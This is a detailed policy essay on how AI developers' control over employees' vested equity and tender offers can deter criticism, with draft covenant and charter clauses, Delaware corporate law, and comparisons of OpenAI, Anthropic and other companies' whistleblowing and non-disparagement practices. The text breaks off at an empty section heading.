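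On 22 July five members of the U.S. Senate (2024), led by Brian Schatz of Hawaii, asked Altman to confirm that OpenAI would not enforce permanent non-disparagement agreements. They also asked whether it would remove any other provisions it could use to penalise employees who raised concerns publicly, such as its power to exclude people from tender offers. If OpenAI would not, they asked it to explain why and describe the internal protections that would prevent misuse.

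In his reply of 31 July, Kwon answered the senators' question about tender offers with a statement about cancellation. He wrote that OpenAI had never cancelled anyone's vested equity, would not do so whatever agreements people had or had not signed, and had updated its documents accordingly. But OpenAI could use its power over tender offers without cancelling any equity. It had already changed its tender rules in June, so Kwon could presumably have answered more directly. Because he did not, former employees had no public commitment from OpenAI on the senators' question.

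Kwon had also cited the employee handbook, which prohibits retaliation against staff who raise concerns. In a further letter dated 8 August, Senator Elizabeth Warren (2024) and Representative Lori Trahan asked which document governs if the handbook conflicts with an employment, severance or non-disparagement agreement. This is worth asking of any such promise, because a court would normally start from the signed agreement, and a protection that exists only in the handbook could fail if the two conflict.

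### New money and money already earned

Many companies ask for a non-disparagement clause in return for severance pay. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote in July 2024 that the company had previously included standard non-disparagement terms in its severance agreements by default, and in some contracts outside the United States, but had never tied them to vested equity. An employee who refused such an agreement lost the severance pay but kept her shares.

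The difference matters most to the person who refuses.

In a hypothetical example, an employee leaves her company with $2 million in vested equity. If the company offers her $50,000 in severance in exchange for a promise of silence, she can refuse and lose only the $50,000. If the company will instead cancel her equity unless she makes the same promise, she loses the entire $2 million by refusing.

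The first company must pay $50,000 for her silence, or more if she holds out, so it has a reason to ask only when it has something particular to settle. The second company pays nothing, so it may as well ask everyone, which is roughly what OpenAI did.

Even when a company pays new money for an employee's silence, the public learns no more than if the employee had been threatened into it, and a rich company can offer a sum that few people would refuse. Anthropic came to accept part of this argument. McCandlish wrote that routinely restricting speech, even in severance agreements, conflicted with the company's mission. AIWI recounts that Anthropic had been removing these restrictions from its standard agreements since 1 June 2024, allowed people who had signed them to say so, and said it would not enforce them against anyone raising safety concerns. One former employee replied that their agreement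 had explicitly barred any mention of it.

A company that may pay for silence but may not threaten earned pay has an incentive to present earned pay as a new benefit. Access to a tender offer is the easiest thing to present this way. If the grant agreement never promised access, the company can describe an invitation to sell as a new benefit and ask for silence in exchange. Extra time to exercise options raises the same problem. A sensible test is to compare the offer with what the company would have given a similar employee without asking for silence, and to treat only the excess as new.

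### A non-forfeiture covenant, clause by clause

A promise in the grant agreement needs a clause that covers every one of the company's powers over vested shares. It could read:

> The Company will not cancel, reduce or repurchase Vested Equity, refuse its transfer, exclude the Holder from a sale, or give the Holder worse sale terms, wholly or partly because the Holder has made or may make a statement about the Company or has declined to promise silence.

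The last few words are essential because OpenAI threatened Kokotajlo's equity when he refused to sign, before he had become a prominent critic. A clause about speech alone might not have protected him. "Wholly or partly" covers mixed motives, since a company can nearly always find a second reason for what it does. The clause covers statements on any subject because a narrower one would let the company dispute whether a remark concerned safety. A company worried about lies could still sue for defamation. It would lose only the ability to punish the speaker itself by taking her shares.

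Another objection is that companies value general releases because they prevent lawsuits. The Delaware Court of Chancery let Cantor Fitzgerald withhold money from a partner who would not sign one. The clause above does not stop a company from asking for a plain waiver of claims. If the company wants vested equity to depend on the waiver, the fair course is to attach the exact text to the grant agreement on the first day, with no terms about speech. Otherwise, it can offer severance in exchange for the waiver. In either case, the waiver must exclude claims under the covenant, because someone who signed a release as broad as OpenAI's could otherwise lose her protection on the day she left.

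The next clause deals with conflicts between documents:

> This covenant prevails over the equity plan, the agreements of any holding company and every company policy, including any term that lets the Company act in its sole discretion.

In the Booz Allen case, the company's express right to buy back shares defeated the retirees' argument based on the duty of good faith. An equity holder therefore needs a promise that expressly overrides such a right. The promise should appear in both the grant agreement and the equity plan, because the agreement may provide that the plan controls if the two conflict. Every entity that holds a power over the equity must also sign. At OpenAI, the employer wrote the letters, but the holding company's manager decided who could sell, and a promise from the employer alone might not bind the holding company.

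A company could accept all of this and remove it a year later, so amendments need their own clause:

> The Company may not amend this covenant without the Holder's separate written consent, and may not make employment, a new grant or participation in a sale depend on that consent.

Equity plans often let the board, or a majority of holders, change terms for everyone. In one Delaware case, such an amendment took away minority investors' right to join a sale. Requiring every holder's consent lets one person block a change that would suit all the others, such as tidying up the share structure before a public offering. But the requirement can apply to this covenant alone, which leaves the rest of the plan easy to amend. Without the second half of the clause, a company could put its request for consent among the papers for next year's grant, and few employees would turn down a grant to preserve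 a right they did not expect to use.

> This covenant continues after employment ends. It binds any company that acquires the Company or exchanges the Vested Equity for other securities.

Former employees are more likely to speak publicly, but company protections often weaken after they leave. In the Future of Life Institute's survey, OpenAI listed current employees and contractors among the people its whistleblowing policy protects, but not former employees. Anthropic and Google DeepMind listed all three groups. If a company is sold, the buyer may also replace the old shares with its own, under its own plan. The company that made the promise could then have no control over the holder's equity.

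Extending the covenant to former employees raises the problem that Mowshowitz pointed out in the release letters. A former employee no longer works for the company, so she gives nothing new in return for a better contract. Both sides can solve this by signing an amendment and exchanging something, even a small sum, since courts generally require each side to give something of value, but the values need not be equal.

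The burden of proof may decide more cases than any other term:

> If the Company takes any of these steps within three years after the Holder makes a public statement about the Company or declines to promise silence, the Company will give written reasons within ten days. In any dispute, the Company must prove that it would have treated a silent holder in the same position the same way.

An employee missing from a list of sellers rarely has the kind of evidence of motive that Calumet had, while the company has the list, the emails and the records of how it treated everyone else. Some people might make a critical remark simply to gain protection, but the company can easily meet its burden of proof where a rule applies to everyone. For example, a company that caps each seller at $10 million can quickly prove that it would have applied the same cap to someone who hadn't criticized it.

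The final clause is about time and money:

> During a dispute the Holder may sell on the same terms as comparable holders, and an independent agent will hold the proceeds until it ends. A Holder who wins recovers her legal fees, and one who loses does not pay the Company's fees if she brought the claim in good faith.

A sale can close before a court hears the dispute. Under this clause, the shares are sold at the offer price and the proceeds are held until the dispute is resolved, so the holder does not bear the risk of a falling share price and the company can still recover the money if it wins. The company would have to include this arrangement in its contract with the investor buying the shares, because the investor has made no promise to the holder.

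Illustration (invented figures). Exclusion from a sale costs a holder $400,000. Her lawyers would charge $250,000 and the company's $500,000, and she has a 60% chance of winning. If each side pays its own lawyers, her expected result is

0.6 × $400,000 − $250,000 = −$10,000.

If the loser pays for both sides, which was the general rule in OpenAI's exit papers, it is

0.6 × $400,000 − 0.4 × $750,000 = −$60,000.

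Under the clause above it is

0.6 × $400,000 − 0.4 × $250,000 = $140,000.

Only the last arrangement gives her a financial reason to bring a claim she will probably win. Under the other two, a company could break the covenant and reasonably expect nobody to sue.

### A company that cites policy instead of speech

A hostile company that excluded someone for criticism would give another reason. Suppose a former researcher tells a newspaper that her old employer cut short its safety tests before a launch. Three months later, the company announces a tender offer and tells her she cannot take part because of a "violation of policy". OpenAI's exit documents in 2024 contained the basis for such an exclusion, since they made access to sales depend on whether OpenAI determined that a person had complied with company policies.

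If the researcher has only the central clause, she must prove that the policy was a pretext. She may succeed if the policy forbids talking to the press, because then the speech itself is the violation. She is much less likely to succeed if the company says she returned her laptop late.

Under the precedence clause, the company can no longer decide for itself whether she broke a policy, and a ban on criticism no longer counts as a policy that can affect her shares. Under the clause on proof, the company has to name the rule she broke and show that it also excluded people who broke the same rule but had not criticized the company. If the rule is about returning laptops on time, and dozens of former employees who stayed silent returned theirs late but still sold their shares, the company will lose. Her own shares are sold during the dispute, which concerns only the proceeds.

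The company's best reply is that she leaked secrets, a charge it can make against almost any informed criticism. In the discussion of *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, the former OpenAI employee at METR observed that confidentiality agreements already prohibit criticism based on what someone saw inside a company, so a non-disparagement clause matters only for criticism based on public information. OpenAI's current *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) lists unauthorised disclosures to third parties, "including media leaks", as misconduct. The web page introducing that policy (OpenAI, 2026) adds that the company's confidentiality agreements still forbid current and former employees to reveal trade secrets, subject to their right to make protected disclosures.

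A covenant that allowed forfeiture for any alleged leak would protect very little. But if leaks could never lead to forfeiture, an engineer could sell a model's source code to a competitor and keep her shares, and no sensible board would agree to that. *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* accepts that companies may protect trade secrets. It also calls for no retaliation against people who publicly share risk-related confidential information after other channels have failed, which is much harder for a company to accept.

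A workable compromise would keep the secrecy rules as they are but let the company take vested equity for theft or a leak only after a court had found that it happened, and only up to the value of the loss the company proved. The company would object that a stolen model could be worth far more than any engineer can repay, and that she might have spent the money by the time of judgment. That concern justifies freezing the sale proceeds if the company sues promptly and persuades a judge that it will probably win, but the court, not the company's own lawyers, should still decide whether a leak occurred. The company would also keep its other remedies, including an injunction against further disclosure.

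A determined company could still sue every critic for breach of confidence, and the fear of being sued would silence some of them. But it would have to pay for a lawsuit, show a judge its evidence and risk losing in public, whereas OpenAI, under its 2024 terms, only needed to send a letter.

The covenant protects holders less against rules that hurt everyone in a group. If a company sets a lower selling limit for all former employees because a few of them are critics, it can truthfully show that it treated silent holders no better. A holder would then have to prove why the company adopted the rule, which the clause on proof was meant to make unnecessary. Only fixed rules on who may sell, and how much, would prevent this.

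### What the companies do now

What the leading AI companies publish on this subject mostly concerns whistleblowing and non-disparagement, and rarely mentions equity. AIWI's *AI Companies*, a comparison of six developers, lists OpenAI as the only one with a full public whistleblowing policy in mid-2026. None of the six published how well its system worked. AIWI's standard for a properly public policy includes a clear statement that the policy creates individually enforceable rights, which distinguish a contract from a policy.

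OpenAI says it has removed non-disparagement clauses except for mutual ones. Its January 2026 policy prohibits "any adverse action" against someone for raising a concern in good faith. The definition's examples concern employment, such as dismissal, demotion and isolation, but the phrase is wide enough to include exclusion from a tender offer, and OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that the ban covers cuts in pay or benefits. The main limits are on who is covered and which disclosures are protected. The policy applies to people working for OpenAI and names former employees only in an appendix for the European Union. It protects reports to public authorities everywhere, but mentions protection for going to the media only in that appendix, and only in narrow circumstances. A former researcher in California who speaks to a newspaper would therefore get little from it. AIWI also found no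 binding language to make the ban on retaliation enforceable beyond what statutes already require.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, the company's main public document on catastrophic risk, goes further on speech. In it, Anthropic commits not to impose non-disparagement obligations that could discourage employees, former employees or job candidates from publicly raising safety concerns. Any such clause it does offer will allow people to raise these concerns and to reveal that the clause exists. The commitment covers former staff and public criticism, both of which OpenAI's policy mostly leaves out, but it is limited to safety and does not cover vested equity or access to sales. Because it is only a policy, the board can change it after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body Anthropic set up to represent its public mission, as long as the company publishes the new version.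 Anthropic has separately published rules against retaliation for reporting breaches of the policy, but AIWI notes that these are not a complete whistleblowing policy and that other misconduct falls under documents the company had not released.

Google DeepMind told the Future of Life Institute that its agreements contain clauses that could restrict public disclosure, but not internal reports or reports to regulators. DeepMind's staff are less exposed to the kind of threats OpenAI made because they can sell vested shares on the stock market.

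At Meta, too, the pressure has come from ordinary contract penalties. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Reporting Culture Whistleblowing Track Record* (2025) reports that the US National Labor Relations Board ruled some of Meta's non-disparagement and confidentiality clauses illegally broad. The company still obtained an order barring Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former policy director, from disparaging it. A British member of parliament said that she faced a $50,000 fine for each breach. Meta replied that she had signed the agreement voluntarily. A covenant about shares would not have helped her, because it would not have released her from the non-disparagement agreement she had already signed.

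The least is known about xAI, the developer of Grok. It told the Future of Life Institute that it had an unpublished whistleblowing policy covering violations of law but not safety concerns in general. It also said the policy did not list specific forms of prohibited retaliation. It did not answer the institute's question about non-disparagement and confidentiality clauses. AIWI reports that the institute gave Anthropic ten out of ten on that question, OpenAI and Google seven each, and Meta and xAI zero.

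One of the available answers came close to a non-forfeiture covenant. It stated that a company's agreements could restrict public disclosure, but that the company had a written policy never to enforce those restrictions against safety disclosures, whether by legal action or by withholding pay or equity. OpenAI and Google DeepMind both said their agreements could restrict public disclosure, but neither chose this answer. It did not apply to Anthropic, which said its agreements contained no such restrictions.

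## Charter provisions and promises that outsiders can enforce

A company that can amend its equity plan can remove the promises in it. The covenant sketched above guards against this by requiring each holder's consent, but it protects only people whose grant agreements contain it, and the company can leave it out of future grants.

A charter provision can cover every holder at once. The charter, which Delaware law calls the certificate of incorporation, ranks above a company's bylaws, plans and policies, so a plan that gives the board sole discretion over sales cannot override it. The board usually needs a stockholder vote to change the charter. Anyone can also get a copy. A user of the forum LessWrong obtained the current and past versions of Anthropic's charter from the State of Delaware for the post *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*. Outsiders could not check this way whether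 OpenAI had amended its grant agreements in 2024.

### What Delaware law allows

Section 102(b)(1) of Delaware's corporation law lets a charter include almost any rule about how the company conducts its affairs, or about the powers of its directors and stockholders, unless the rule conflicts with state law. This easily covers a promise not to use shares against critics. Under Section 102(f), a charter cannot require a stockholder who loses a lawsuit over the company's internal affairs to pay the company's legal fees. The company could still try to get those fees through a separate agreement that the employee signs, as OpenAI did in its exit papers.

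Section 242 governs charter amendments. The teaching text on Open Casebook explains that the board must propose a change and holders of a majority of the outstanding shares must then approve it. Because stockholders cannot start the process, an existing clause is protected from a sudden vote, but employees cannot put a new clause to a vote unless the board wants one. A charter can set a higher threshold, such as two thirds, and section 242(b)(4) then requires the same vote to remove that threshold.

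Section 102(a)(4) of the Delaware Code requires a company with several classes of shares to list them in its charter, which can give each class different rights. Under section 242(b)(2), an amendment that would adversely change the "powers, preferences, or special rights" of a class's shares also needs a separate vote by that class, even if the class normally has no vote.

The Delaware courts have read those words narrowly. In 2022 Fox Corporation's voting stockholders approved a charter amendment that protected its officers from some claims for damages. Holders of its non-voting shares argued that they had lost a right to sue and should have had their own vote. The Delaware Supreme Court disagreed in a 2024 opinion by Chief Justice Seitz, holding that the right to sue was not a special right of that class. A charter clause that only promised fair treatment to "employees" might fail the same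 test, because it would describe a group of people rather than a right attached to a class of shares.

Under Section 202, a new transfer restriction does not bind shares already issued unless the holder agrees to it or votes for it. A company therefore cannot wait until a shareholder criticises it and then amend the charter to stop her from selling. But the section expressly allows restrictions that require the company's consent to a transfer, and most employees of private companies accept one when they receive their grants. The rule is most useful to the few who did not. An employee who votes for a long package of amendments before a financing could also bind herself to a restriction she never noticed. The section covers corporations, so it would not have helped people who held units in OpenAI's holding company, which was a limited liability company.

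The newest tool is section 122(18), which Delaware's legislature added in 2024 after the Court of Chancery struck down much of an agreement that gave the founder of the investment bank Moelis a veto over many board decisions. It lets a corporation contract with current or prospective stockholders to refrain from specified actions, or to get a named person's consent first. An AI company could use it to promise that it will not exclude any former employee from a sale without an outside body's approval. It could make this contract with the employees themselves or with a stockholder who has no financial interest in the matter. However, the company could not enforce or perform the contract where it conflicts with the company's charter, and the parties could later agree to cancel it. If the employees are not parties, the contract should give them the right to sue and require their consent to any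 cancellation.

### A clause for holders who speak

A charter clause could read:

> The Corporation and its affiliates shall not cancel or repurchase vested equity, refuse its transfer or limit its sale because the holder has spoken about the Corporation or has declined to promise not to. This is a special right of the Employee Shares. No one may remove or weaken it, by amendment, merger, conversion or otherwise, without the approval of two thirds of the Employee Shares held by people who are not directors, officers or founders.

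The second sentence addresses the Fox decision by attaching the right to a class of shares. The third prevents the people employees are most likely to criticise from removing the protection by vote. Holders could ask the Court of Chancery to enforce the clause, since section 111 gives that court jurisdiction over charter disputes.

People with options or restricted stock units would be protected but could not vote, because they own no shares until they exercise the options or the units turn into stock. They could be most of the staff at a young company.

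### Removing it or going around it

Without the third sentence, a board and a controlling stockholder could repeal the clause by an ordinary amendment, needing at most a simple majority of the employee class as well. The words "merger, conversion or otherwise" are just as important, because in a merger under section 251 the board and a majority of the voting power can exchange everyone's shares for shares in another company whose charter lacks the clause. Delaware courts treat a merger and an amendment as legally separate even when they have the same result. In *Elliott Associates v. Avatex* (1998), preferred stockholders got a class vote on a merger because their charter covered changes "by merger, consolidation or otherwise". In an earlier case, holders whose charter lacked such words had lost.

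A gap in a charter's wording can let a controlling holder avoid a supermajority vote, as happened at the advertising technology company The Trade Desk. Its charter required a two-thirds vote to amend, repeal or adopt any provision. In 2024 its board proposed turning the company into a Nevada corporation under section 266, which requires only a simple majority, and the chief executive controlled about 49% of the votes. Vice Chancellor Fioravanti ruled that the two-thirds requirement did not apply to the conversion. If an employee clause had a similar gap, a move to another state could remove it without many shareholders realizing that the vote affected speech.

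Creating a new holding company through an ordinary merger raises a similar risk. Section 251(g) lets the company create one without a stockholder vote, but the new parent's charter must then be essentially identical to the old one, so the clause would survive.

The board could also get around the clause less openly. If the charter authorises enough shares, it could issue employee shares to loyal current staff until they outnumber the former employees. Or it could leave the clause unchanged and pay new staff in units of a separate entity, as OpenAI did with Aestas. The clause includes the word "affiliates" to prevent this, although a court might hesitate to bind an entity that never signed the charter. Both methods take more time and leave more evidence than amending a plan, which may be enough to deter a company that wants to punish only one or two critics.

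### The clause at Anthropic

Stokel-Walker (2026), in *As Anthropic Goes Public*, reported that the company became publicly traded on 19 November 2026. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 26 October, describes five classes of stock:

| Class | Holder | Vote | Economic rights |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors and others | One vote per share | Yes |
| N | Mainly strategic business partners | None, except where the law requires one | Yes |
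| T | Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects a majority of the board | No |
| F | A company owned by the seven co-founders | 50.1% on general stockholder matters | No |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters | No |

*Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'* (Ya Libnan, 2026), a Reuters report based on an early copy of the filing, describes a seven-seat board. The trust elects four directors, and the Class F and Class A holders elect three. If this charter included an employee clause with no special protection, repealing it would require four directors and a majority of the stockholder votes, which the founders' single share would supply alone. *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) quotes the company's warning that Class A holders "generally will not be able to affect the outcome" of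 any stockholder vote.

The founders would still need the support of at least one director chosen by the trust, as long as all seven seats were full. This requirement makes a bare charter clause noticeably firmer than a promise in a plan, but a vacancy could remove it. loops (2026), in *Anthropic's corporate structure*, found in early October that one of the trust's four seats was empty and that the charter then in force let the chief executive break ties. Two founders and the investors' director could therefore have outvoted the three directors chosen by the trust.

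The trust would have no vote on a repeal, because Class T votes only on directors. A former employee also could not expect the trust to rule on her complaint, because the trustees have no authority over day-to-day management (Popular AI, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*). The trustees could refuse to re-elect directors who let the company punish a critic, but this would do little for the critic's shares in the meantime.

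Anthropic could use its charter to give the trust a direct veto over changes to an employee clause, as it has done for Class T stock. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes how the company created Class T by amending its charter. Under the version that loops examined, nobody could convert Class T into ordinary stock without the consent of the trust and a supermajority of several other classes. A similar requirement would suit an employee clause because the trustees are meant to have no financial stake in the company. The company could also sign a section 122(18) contract with the trust, which qualifies because it owns a share.

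Class E is the other obvious candidate. Business Standard's *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (2026) described the planned class as a tie-breaker on some corporate issues, and Mowshowitz (2026) concluded in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that founders and employees together can overrule the trust. Giving the class a vote on the speech clause would be a small extension of that role. But an employee's money is in her other shares. And if people lose their Class E stock when they leave, I would not count on Class E alone, because the former employees who most need the clause would have to rely on colleagues who still work for the founders.

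Attaching the right to Class A shares would give their holders a separate vote in which the founders' 50.1% would not count. The founders would still have some influence, since Lichtenberg says they own about 240 million Class A shares each. But public investors would hold the deciding votes, and they may care much more about the share price than about a former researcher's freedom to criticise the company.

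The balance would shift again if the founders left. Their special share ends after 90 days with fewer than three of them in the founders' company. The Class A holders would then decide general stockholder votes, and KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that the board would be divided into three groups with three-year terms. Within a few years, very different voters could decide whether to keep a clause that depended on the present founders' goodwill.

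### OpenAI and California's attorney general

In October 2025 OpenAI turned its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose as well as profit. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, supervises charities that hold assets in the state, including OpenAI's nonprofit parent. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) records the terms on which Bonta agreed not to object to the change.

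The nonprofit controls the new company through Class N stock (unrelated to Anthropic's Class N), which lets it appoint and remove the directors. The company also needs the nonprofit's written approval to change its corporate governance guidelines or Article III of its charter, which states the mission. If OpenAI put an employee clause in Article III, the nonprofit could veto its removal. A careful drafter would want that veto to cover changes made "by way of merger or otherwise", wording the memorandum already uses in a separate veto over changes that harm the Class N stock.

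It is less clear how independent that veto would be. The memorandum requires only two nonprofit directors, including the chair of the nonprofit's safety committee, to stay off the company's board. The rest can sit on both boards and so approve their own proposals. Formal control can also fail under pressure. Stokel-Walker recalls that OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in November 2023, but he returned four days later after an employee revolt and pressure from investors, and most of the directors behind the dismissal left.

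Another paragraph of the memorandum requires OpenAI's charter to make directors consider only the mission, and not stockholders' financial interests, on safety and security issues. A former employee punished for a safety warning could argue that the board broke this rule if it acted to protect the share price. OpenAI would probably answer that deciding who may join a tender offer is a financial matter, and nothing in the memorandum settles the point.

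The memorandum contains no promise about employees' equity or speech, and one paragraph excludes any understanding not written in the memorandum. The parties could have included such a promise, since other terms also go beyond charitable assets, such as keeping the headquarters in California, reducing risks to teenagers and publishing an annual report on the mission. The promise would also have been relevant to the nonprofit's work, because its safety committee can halt the release of a model only if it learns of the danger, and an employee who fears for her shares is less likely to speak up.

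Enforcement would be the weak point because employees are not parties to the agreement. The parties are the attorney general and the nonprofit, and disputes go to the Superior Court in San Francisco. California law sometimes lets outsiders enforce a contract made for their benefit, but courts are cautious when the promise was made to a government. In *Martinez v. Socoma Companies* (1974), the California Supreme Court refused to let residents of East Los Angeles sue companies that had promised the US government to hire and train unemployed people there. The residents would have benefited, but the contracts showed no intention to let them claim damages.

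A promise to employees would therefore need a sentence naming holders of vested equity as intended beneficiaries who may sue. The company that issues the shares should sign too, since the nonprofit signed the existing document. Without those additions, a former employee excluded from a share sale could only complain to the attorney general, who might reasonably decide that one person's shares did not justify a lawsuit. The attorney general would be more useful against a general practice, such as requiring every departing employee to promise silence. The memorandum provides for quarterly meetings with the company's senior staff, where the attorney general's office could ask for figures on exclusions from share sales.

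The two parties can end the memorandum by written agreement, without anyone else's consent. A critic quoted by Fortune (2026) would not be surprised if OpenAI asked to modify the agreement should its structure make a stock market listing difficult. If the memorandum contained a protection for employees, they could lose it through such a request. It currently contains none. The attorney general's bargaining power is greatest when OpenAI needs something, so the attorney general could respond to the request by asking for a clause that protects employees.

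### Suing under public benefit law

OpenAI and Anthropic are both public benefit corporations, but that status does not by itself give their employees a legal claim. Directors must balance stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and the stated public benefit. Although a former employee who loses the chance to sell her shares is affected, directors owe her no duty on that account under section 365(b) of Delaware's corporation law.

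Stockholders can sue over the balancing requirement, but section 367 sets a minimum holding. Plaintiffs must together own at least 2% of the shares or, at a listed company, shares worth $2 million if that is less. KSL gave Anthropic's expected valuation as $1.5 trillion before the listing. At that value, the private-company threshold would have been

0.02 × $1.5 trillion = $30 billion.

The listing lowered the shareholding needed to sue from 2% of the company to $2 million in stock. One long-serving employee might hold that much, and ten with $200,000 each could sue together. Employees of a private company have almost no chance of reaching 2%.

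Even plaintiffs who qualify would probably lose. Section 365(b) protects a balancing decision if the directors were informed and had no conflict of interest, unless no person of ordinary, sound judgment would have approved it. A board could say it excluded a critic to protect confidential research, and a court would rarely reject that reason under this test. The minimum holding and this lenient test apply to claims about balancing, but someone with an express right in the charter or a contract can sue over that right however few shares she owns.

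### Whether companies would accept it

The published accounts of these two structures describe no clause that protects employees' equity when they speak. Neither Anthropic's summary of its share classes nor the list of charter terms in OpenAI's memorandum mentions one. The loops post mentions none in Anthropic's earlier charter, but it focuses on who controls the company and mostly leaves out economic rights. These accounts are not complete charters, so either company could still have such a clause, as could other AI developers.

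Companies have reasons to avoid such a charter provision. A charter is hard to amend, and a badly worded sentence could stop a company from complying with sanctions or securities law. Investors may dislike a class vote that lets a small group delay a merger worth billions, perhaps in the hope of being paid to drop its objection. Directors also cannot foresee every case. KSL reported that Anthropic, in its filing, defended planning for the possible end of the trust's special stock as a way to "preserve long-term flexibility if circumstances change". A board could make the same argument about employees' shares, which Anthropic's remark did not address.

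Much of this objection is about drafting. The clause above forbids the company from acting for one reason, so it could still block a transfer because of sanctions or cap everyone's sales. Mergers are harder to handle, but the class votes only if the deal would remove the protection, and a buyer can avoid the vote by adopting the same clause. Anthropic has also shown that a company can accept a rigid charter when it values the result, since it warned investors that its governance might lead to decisions that reduce the value of their shares. A board that still feared a permanent mistake could let the clause expire for new grants after ten years and keep it for everyone who already held shares.

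## Who decides who may sell in a tender offer

A covenant or charter clause can forbid a company to punish its critics, but the company still runs the sale in which those critics hope to sell their shares. Another approach is to let someone else decide who may sell. OpenAI's staff will depend on that decision for some time, because the company has postponed the stock market listing that would let them sell without such approval. In September, Garfinkle's *Sam Altman says OpenAI’s IPO window has been pushed to 2027* (2026) reported that Altman thought it an "ill-advised moment to go public". By December, EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026) reported that the listing was expected in the first half of 2027.

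### From price to payment

Wilson (2026) cites an estimate in *AI liquidity* that OpenAI had completed at least eight share sales in five years, bringing its employees more than $9 billion. Tender offers go through roughly the same stages, and the company makes a choice at each.

| Stage | What the company decides | What a critic could suffer |
|---|---|---|
| Start | Whether to hold a sale, and when | No sale, or one after the price has fallen |
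| Price | What to agree with the buyer, or what to pay if it is the buyer | A low price, like everyone else |
| Eligibility | Which people and which shares qualify | Exclusion |
| Limits | How much each person may sell | A lower limit |
| Information | What sellers learn about the company | A sale made in ignorance |
| Orders | How long holders have to decide | Too little time to take advice |
| Excess orders | Whose orders to cut | The largest cut |
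| Payment | Whether to approve each transfer | A refusal at the last moment |

The price is the hardest of these to use against one person. OpenAI told CNBC in June 2024 that it had always offered the same price to "all eligible current and former employees", regardless of what they had signed. That statement did not cover anyone OpenAI might find ineligible. In late May a former employee had asked the company under what circumstances, if any, it would exclude people from tender offers. He had received no reply when CNBC published its story.

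Eligibility rules that look neutral can produce very different results. For the October 2025 round, *OpenAI staffers to sell $6 billion in stock to SoftBank, other investors* (Clark, 2025) reported that sellers needed two years' service at the company. Particle.news' *OpenAI Upsizes Employee Share Sale to $10.3 Billion at $500 Billion Valuation* instead reported that they needed to have held their shares for more than two years. Andrew Ho, who left OpenAI after eight months, could never meet the first rule, but he could meet the second by waiting. A company that picks its rule shortly before each round can pick one to include or exclude particular people.

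### OpenAI's three groups of sellers

OpenAI held three tender rounds between mid-2021 and March 2024. An internal overview that CNBC obtained shows that the company divided sellers into three groups. Current employees sold first, and in at least two rounds each could sell up to $10 million. Former employees usually sold months later, and in those two rounds their limit was $2 million. Palazzolo and Victor reported one of these later invitations in *OpenAI Expands $86 Billion Tender Offer, Inviting Former Employees*. People who had left for a competitor could not join the tender offer and had to sell in separate deals, either to OpenAI or to an investor it had approved in advance.

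Illustration. Two people each hold $10 million in vested shares, the price stays constant, and the company holds one round a year. The current employee sells everything in the first round. The former employee needs

$10 million ÷ $2 million = 5 rounds.

She sells her last shares four years after her first. After the first round she still has $8 million that she can turn into cash only with the company's permission. If she fears a 5% chance that criticism would shut her out for good and leave those shares worthless to her, speaking has an expected cost of

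0.05 × $8 million = $400,000.

Her colleague might lose his job for speaking, but he has no vested shares left to lose.

If the price rises, she may never finish. Suppose it rises by 25% between rounds. Before the second round her holding is worth

($10 million − $2 million) × 1.25 = $10 million,

so she is back where she started, and the same thing happens every year. She does get richer, but she remains just as dependent on the company. OpenAI's valuation rose from about $86 billion in early 2024 to $852 billion in the summer of 2026, and new money from investors accounts for only part of the increase.

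According to OpenAI's document, letting current employees sell first avoided delaying them and let the company learn how much they wanted to sell before it committed to terms for former employees. That may justify a later date for former employees, but it does not justify a limit one fifth as high, since OpenAI could have raised the limit once it knew how much room remained in the offer.

OpenAI separated competitors' staff to protect its secrets. It wrote that the law obliged it to give "certain information" to everyone who bought or sold in the same offer. In earlier rounds it had disclosed detailed financial data and information about its dealings with Microsoft, even while the two companies were still negotiating.

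Regulation 14E, a set of rules from the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), applies to tender offers for shares in both private and public companies. An offer must ordinarily stay open for at least 20 business days, and the buyer must then pay promptly. The statute behind the regulation also forbids misleading statements and omissions, so a buyer who knows about a valuable unannounced deal takes a serious risk by letting employees sell without knowing about it. The regulation does not list the documents a private company must hand over, so the company has to judge what sellers need to know.

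A clean data room would meet much of OpenAI's concern. The seller's own lawyer or financial adviser, bound by confidentiality, would read the documents on a controlled system and tell the seller only whether the price looked reasonable. A neutral agent could keep the information even further from a rival. The seller would tell the agent in advance how much she wanted to sell and her lowest price, and the agent would read the documents and decide for her within those instructions.

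Neither arrangement completely removes the legal risk. The seller could later complain that she had lacked important information, and federal law voids contract terms that waive compliance with the statute. But OpenAI already took that risk in its separate deals, which were meant to keep the information from people at competitors. The lawyers CNBC consulted saw another risk in these deals, because California law protects people who move to a competitor. One lawyer described OpenAI's treatment of them as "undue pressure". OpenAI also set a lower sales limit for former employees who had retired or gone to a university, although the secrecy argument did not apply to them.

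### The change of June 2024

Within weeks OpenAI abandoned most of this system. Newsio's *OpenAI walks back controversial stock sale policies* describes a document that the company shared through its equity administration software. Under it, current and former employees would have the same limit on sales, and former employees working for competitors could sell in the official tender offers on the same terms as other former employees. OpenAI also promised not to enforce any provision that forced holders to sell back their equity at fair market value, and to revise its documents accordingly.

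Current staff kept one advantage. If holders wanted to sell more than investors had agreed to buy, OpenAI would fill current staff's orders first and cut those of former staff.

The change removed the worst differences between groups but did less to protect individuals. Newsio's account mentions no change to the policy-compliance condition in the exit documents. A company that treats former employees generously as a group can still use such a condition against one of them. OpenAI announced the equal limits in a policy document, so it could presumably change them in another.

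The document also did not cover donation rounds, in which OpenAI had let current employees give vested equity to charity and receive a tax benefit. According to earlier messages, future rounds would probably be open only to active employees. For someone who plans to give away much of her equity, being excluded from these rounds could matter as much as being excluded from a sale.

### The rounds that followed

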